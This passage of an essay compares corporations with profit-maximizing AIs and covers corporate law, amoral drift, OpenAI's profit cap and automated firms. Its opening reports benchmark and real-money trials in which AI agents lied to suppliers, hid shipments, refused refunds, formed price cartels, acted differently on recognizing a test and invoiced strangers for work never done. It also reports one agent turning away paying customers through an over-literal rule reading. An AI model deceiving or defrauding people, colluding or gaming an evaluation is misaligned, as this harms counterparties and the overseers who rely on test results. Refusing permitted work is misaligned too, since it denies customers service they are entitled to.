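| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but falsely told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its own supplier and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price, which saved Opus 5.5 35 cents per soda.

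These models lied to increase the bank balance, which was both what the instructions asked for and what the score measured, so they were not gaming the measure. Their lies are the same kind of misconduct as the insider trade and the bankers' cheating of customers. The instructions are partly to blame because an employer who tells an agent that only the balance counts has given it no reason to consider suppliers.

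But cheating did not reliably raise profits. Astra earned the most without lying, while Opus 5.5 lied and came last of the five. Some evidence points the other way. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that an earlier Claude model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These results cannot show how much misconduct adds to profits, because each model had only a handful of runs and the models differ in skill as well as honesty.

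They also come from a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that Opus 5 might act differently in a live business. By November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. A benchmark score is also a proxy for how well a model would run a real business, and it becomes a poor one when the model behaves as if it were taking an exam, which makes good conduct in the test equally hard to interpret.

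### Real money

Two recent experiments avoided this difficulty by letting AIs trade with the public. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They had no revenue in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices. Qwen was attempting ordinary fraud, because any stranger who paid would have handed over real money. If the lab had scored the models on the amount they invoiced, the same act would have been a way of pretending to make money, and Qwen would have looked successful.

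Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. They could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing.

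Astra turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. One customer wanted to book a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs joked that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

Astra had cheated nobody, and its small loss was real. But the test was meant to find out whether AIs can build a profitable business, and profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of that, because advertising costs money immediately and customers may take weeks to arrive. A longer test might have ranked Fable first, or shown that its advertising would never pay for itself.

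## The whole company as a maximizer of shareholder value

If the company itself is like an AI that maximizes paperclips, with shareholder value in place of paperclips, it would not help much for a bank to dismiss employees who game their targets or for a developer to rewrite an AI's instructions.

Levine's columns comparing Altman and bank employees with AI only hint at this larger claim. He came close to it in September 2021, when he suggested that politics had become vicious because Facebook's algorithm maximizes engagement and vicious posts are engaging. But the maximizer in that account is the company's software rather than the company itself, and Levine added that he was probably exaggerating the algorithm's role and understating the agency of Facebook's users.

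### Chief executives and nuns

Levine's Bloomberg column *Gold Is Worth More in New York* (February 13, 2025) describes how hard managers pursue profit. Nuns sometimes buy a few shares in a company so that they can submit shareholder proposals, such as a request for a report on climate change. In what Levine calls the traditional model, nuns think about giving to the poor and chief executives about maximizing profits. The two still agree on a great deal. Both oppose murder, nuns because it is a sin and chief executives because the scandal would hurt "long-term risk-adjusted profitability". Treating workers and customers well is probably profitable too. Levine expects chief executives to be more ruthless than nuns only "at the margin".

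A chief executive who really thought about murder this way would refrain from it only while regulators and the public made it unprofitable. The paperclip AI likewise behaves like a good factory manager only as long as that produces the most paperclips. Actual executives have other reasons not to kill people, and the joke depends on everyone knowing that.

The column also describes conservative shareholders who accuse chief executives of being too "woke" and want them to cut back on diversity and environmental programs. If these shareholders are right that such programs waste money, managers are less single-minded about profit than they are in the traditional model.

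### Slow AIs

In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), Tim Maly compared corporations to a hypothetical AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed continuously. "We already have one of those," Maly wrote. He suggested that firms had long made money by inventing things and improving their customers' lives, which kept the pursuit of profit close to human welfare, though not identical to it. In his account, they then gained enough power to reshape the world to suit themselves.

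If Maly is right, the good that profit-seeking firms did in the past is weak evidence about what they will do now. But he offers little evidence of a turning point, and American railroads were already buying political influence in the nineteenth century. He admitted that his argument was hastily put together and needed "about a million caveats".

By 2017 the idea was common enough for Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, to complain of "constant hot takes" that capitalism is the real superintelligent AI. *AI and capitalism* (2017), a blog post, describes its writer's dismay at reading this, because his own most popular post had made exactly that argument.

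Ted Chiang published his version on BuzzFeed that December. In a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Chiang was criticizing technology billionaires, who he thought imagined an AI that would stop at nothing because they ran their own companies that way.

In a talk he published in January 2018, Charles Stross called corporations old, slow AIs. He wanted to use their history to forecast what computer-based AI would do. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) describes his idea and goes further, suggesting that asking a corporation to act ethically may be like asking the paperclip machine to stop before it has used up the planet. CFA Institute's *On Paper Clips and Shareholder Value* (2020) gave professional investors a milder version, in which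 maximizing profit is fine until a company starts harming society.

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argued in 2023 that executives and directors fail to rein in the company because companies pay them partly in stock options, which become more valuable as the share price rises. This gives them, he wrote, "the same reward function as the machine" they are supposed to govern. His examples include Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. For AI, he recommended measures such as registering powerful models and auditing them under common standards, much as public companies have to disclose their finances.

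Maly and Chiang were criticizing capitalism, Stross was making a forecast and O'Reilly was arguing for regulation. Levine mostly uses the comparison with AI to explain a dispute at a particular company, which doesn't require deciding whether corporations in general are out of control.

Profit differs from paperclips in a way that matters for all four versions of the larger claim. Profit is what remains after a company has paid its suppliers, workers and lenders, and the money comes from customers who could usually have spent it on something else. A company therefore tends to profit by making something people want, whereas Bostrom's AI goes on making paperclips that nobody wants. But a company can also profit by addicting its customers, shutting out competitors or leaving other people to live with its pollution. O'Reilly's examples, which are mostly of this kind, are good evidence that the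 pursuit of profit can do great harm, but they do not show that it usually does.

### Alexander's reply to Chiang

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander accepted the likeness between companies and AI. He wrote that evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for getting elected and capitalism for money, and that a future superintelligence would be another nonhuman optimizer. He objected to Chiang's use of the likeness to make fears about AI look absurd. Fusion power plants resemble stars because the same process drives both, he argued, but nobody concludes that fusion plants can never exist. In his view, if companies do harm by pursuing a narrow goal, that is a reason to worry more about an AI that pursues one.

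Alexander was also suspicious of the claim that billionaires were projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines. He argued that when a patient says her husband hates their children, a clever amateur can always reply that she secretly hates them herself, even when the husband really is abusing them. The theory of AI risk also came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up. Alexander compared Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities worry about it and Hollywood has its own scandals.

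Several of Alexander's readers answered that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI to make his point vivid. On that reading, much of Alexander's reply misses his point. But Chiang also wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form, including a benevolent genie or a mathematician that only proves theorems. This is an argument about AI, and it is weak because if a superintelligence could take almost any form, nobody has grounds for assuming that it will take a harmless one.

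Other readers asked why anyone would single out corporations, since any economic system can give people bad incentives. Alexander's list of optimizers supports their objection. A political party that will do anything to win an election also uses many clever people to pursue a narrow goal.

A common objection to the comparison is that companies consist of people, who hold them back. Alexander's reply is that Facebook "knows" that people enjoy spending time together offline, because it is made of "human subunits" who know it, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge. He is probably right that knowledge alone changes little when someone's job rewards ignoring it. But people also refuse instructions, leak documents and resign, and a company that needs their work has to take some account of what they want.

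### Share price and the people who own shares

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has pointed out that a company can raise its share price and leave its own shareholders worse off. One of his examples is an investor who owns shares in two competitors. Suppose the investor owns 1% of each, and company A adds $10 billion to its own value by destroying company B, which was worth $30 billion. A's managers have done what their shareholders supposedly want, but this investor has lost $200 million overall, after gaining $100 million on A and losing $300 million on B.

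Many investors are in this position, because a diversified portfolio usually includes competing firms. Drexler thinks people become complacent about corporate behavior when they confuse the value of shares with the good of shareholders. The share price is itself a proxy measure, so a company could have loyal managers and well-designed targets for its staff and still fail the people it supposedly exists to serve.

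Telling managers to serve the investor's whole portfolio might not be an improvement. If A destroyed B by selling a better and cheaper product, A's customers gained from the competition that cost the investor $200 million. Managers protecting the portfolio might stop competing, and customers would then pay more.

### What the law asks of directors

The comparison with a paperclip machine is most convincing if the law forces companies to maximize profit. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes boards as "compelled" to serve shareholders by maximizing the value of the company's capital. American courts say a business exists mainly for its shareholders' benefit, but they rarely make directors prove that a decision was the most profitable.

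Henry Ford exceeded his legal discretion when he stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production, cut the price of his cars and employ more people. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, but it let the expansion go ahead because judges are not business experts. In 1968 an Illinois court declined to interfere under the business judgment rule when a Chicago Cubs shareholder sued over the team's refusal to install lights for night games. The shareholder said the refusal was losing the team money. The club's president reportedly believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood.

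Directors get into more trouble if they openly disown profit. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a defense against eBay, a minority shareholder in Craigslist. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster, had set it up partly to preserve the site's public-spirited culture. The judge would not accept a policy that admittedly aimed not to maximize the company's value for its stockholders. Directors are much safer if they say that generosity will pay in the long run, and Levine's remark about treating workers and customers well shows how easily they can say it. They have less discretion when they sell the company because, as Levine explains in the column about the nuns, a company never has to sell itself but must take the highest bid once it decides to.

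Some companies have gone further and changed the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026) says that directors at both companies have missions that allow or even require them to sacrifice stockholders' profits for humanity. An ordinary board can often do a little of this without admitting it. The law therefore gives companies a general goal and a lot of discretion, which is very different from an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. If companies behave like maximizers, most of the pressure to do so must come from something other than the law.

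### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one source of that pressure, which they called amoral drift. Suppose a company has many small shareholders, each owning one share worth $100. A bidder offers $110 a share, planning to save money by dumping waste in a river. Each shareholder would give up $30 to keep the river clean, so if they decided together they would turn down the extra $10. But each decides alone, and one sale almost never determines whether the bid succeeds. A shareholder who refuses to sell gives up $10 and probably gets the dirty river anyway. Nearly everyone therefore sells, and the company dumps the waste even though most of its owners opposed it.

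*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to AI companies, which have needed enormous amounts of outside money. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Raising money can cause drift without a takeover, and Levine described an example in his February 2025 column. OpenAI had attracted investors while telling them that its duty was to humanity, not to them, a sales pitch Levine called "business negging". Eventually it needed so much money that investors insisted on ordinary shares in "a normal company that has normal obligations to them to maximize their profits".

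Competition made this harder to resist. Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and said he would withdraw if it gave up its plan to convert. Staying a nonprofit would have ended Musk's bid, but his own AI company, xAI, could already sell investors the ordinary shares they wanted. Wanting to keep up was enough to put OpenAI's leaders under pressure, even if they had become no greedier.

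A company's mission statement does not show how far it has turned to maximizing shareholder value. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to benefit humanity. Yet Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional company whose shareholders expect profits.

A company free from shareholder pressure does not necessarily pursue a better goal, either. In *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire*, a mid-2026 essay in the Economist, O'Reilly still calls corporations "a kind of artificial intelligence", but he says Musk is not maximizing shareholder value at SpaceX. Musk kept about 85% of the votes when the company went public, and can spend shareholders' money on Mars, robots and AI. In 2023 O'Reilly worried that executives were too closely tied to the share price, but he now worries that Musk has escaped every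 check, including the share price.

### A limit on the goal

OpenAI tried to keep investors' money without giving them an unlimited claim by capping their profits. In his Bloomberg column *Who Owns OpenAI?* (October 21, 2024), Levine worked out what Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment entitled it to. Microsoft would get nothing from the first $194 million of profit, 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and then 49% until it reached its cap. Levine did not know the cap, so he assumed ten times the investment, or $137.5 billion.

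| OpenAI's total profit | Microsoft's part | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| $1 billion | $600 million | 60% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% |

The $157 billion was OpenAI's valuation at the time, which Levine used as a rough estimate of its future profits. He wondered how many ordinary shares Microsoft should get in exchange for this odd claim. He joked that Microsoft's bankers would have to argue that OpenAI's profits would be modest, while OpenAI's bankers would argue that they would be astronomical.

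The cap also looks like a limit on a maximizer, although Levine does not present it that way. On his figures, Microsoft reaches its cap of $137.5 billion when OpenAI's total profits are about $272 billion, and it gains nothing from profits beyond that. Suppose OpenAI could either earn $272 billion for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. Without a cap, the gamble would be worth about $490 billion to Microsoft on average, so Microsoft would do better with the gamble. The cap reduces that average to $13.75 billion, so Microsoft should prefer the certain $137.5 billion.

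This is useful if the gamble involves releasing a dangerous AI, but the protection is incomplete. Below the cap, Microsoft wanted more profit just as any investor does, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when Levine wrote. The nonprofit received everything above the cap, so the people running OpenAI could still have wanted unlimited profits to spend on its mission. The cap also depended on investors continuing to accept it. Levine noted that OpenAI could have become a for-profit company and kept the complicated formula, but that this would have made it hard to sell more stock. OpenAI needed capital, so it abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before returns had come close to reaching it.

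### A company without employees

Two years before he replied to Chiang, Alexander considered what would happen if people stopped holding companies back. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagines a battery company with an inventor who wants to help humanity, workers who are supporting their families, a chief executive who wants a yacht and customers who drive their children to soccer practice. The company seeks profit, but it depends on people who want other things. Then it replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms, because each change is profitable. An algorithm-run fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Every firm in the chain now pursues only growth. Alexander admitted that he had probably gone too far, but thought the early steps were already familiar.

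How well employees restrain a company depends partly on how independently they decide. Suppose a fraud needs the help of 20 employees, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the company replaces them with 20 copies of one AI model that all decide alike, the chance falls to 10%. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots for a similar reason.

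Automation could also make fraud less likely. A model trained to refuse fraud 99% of the time would prevent it more reliably than the 20 people. Models differ widely in what they refuse to do. Andon Labs found that one Claude model joined price cartels, while its successor refused to. Human staff don't always restrain the pursuit of profit either. OpenAI's employees sided with the business against the board. Automation would give the companies that train the models, and the customers that instruct them, much more say over what a firm's workforce will refuse to do.

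According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, American law requires corporate managers to be natural persons but lets other kinds of firm have managers that are only legal persons. The article recommends allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that anyone could in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Lynn LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) that entities with no human controllers greatly worsen the threat from AI. Requiring human managers would also do little to limit an AI's control of a corporation if the human directors approved whatever it recommended.

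In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed the political and economic dangers of automating mental work. He also thinks AI might bring great abundance and unprecedented human freedom.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* mentions the DAO, an early experiment in automating a company's governance, as an example of the trend. The DAO was a leaderless investment fund that ran on the Ethereum computer network and allocated money according to its members' votes. In June 2016, within weeks of the essay's publication, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and drained about a third of its money. The fund had no manager who could stop the withdrawals, so Ethereum's developers and users agreed to alter the network's records and return the money to investors.
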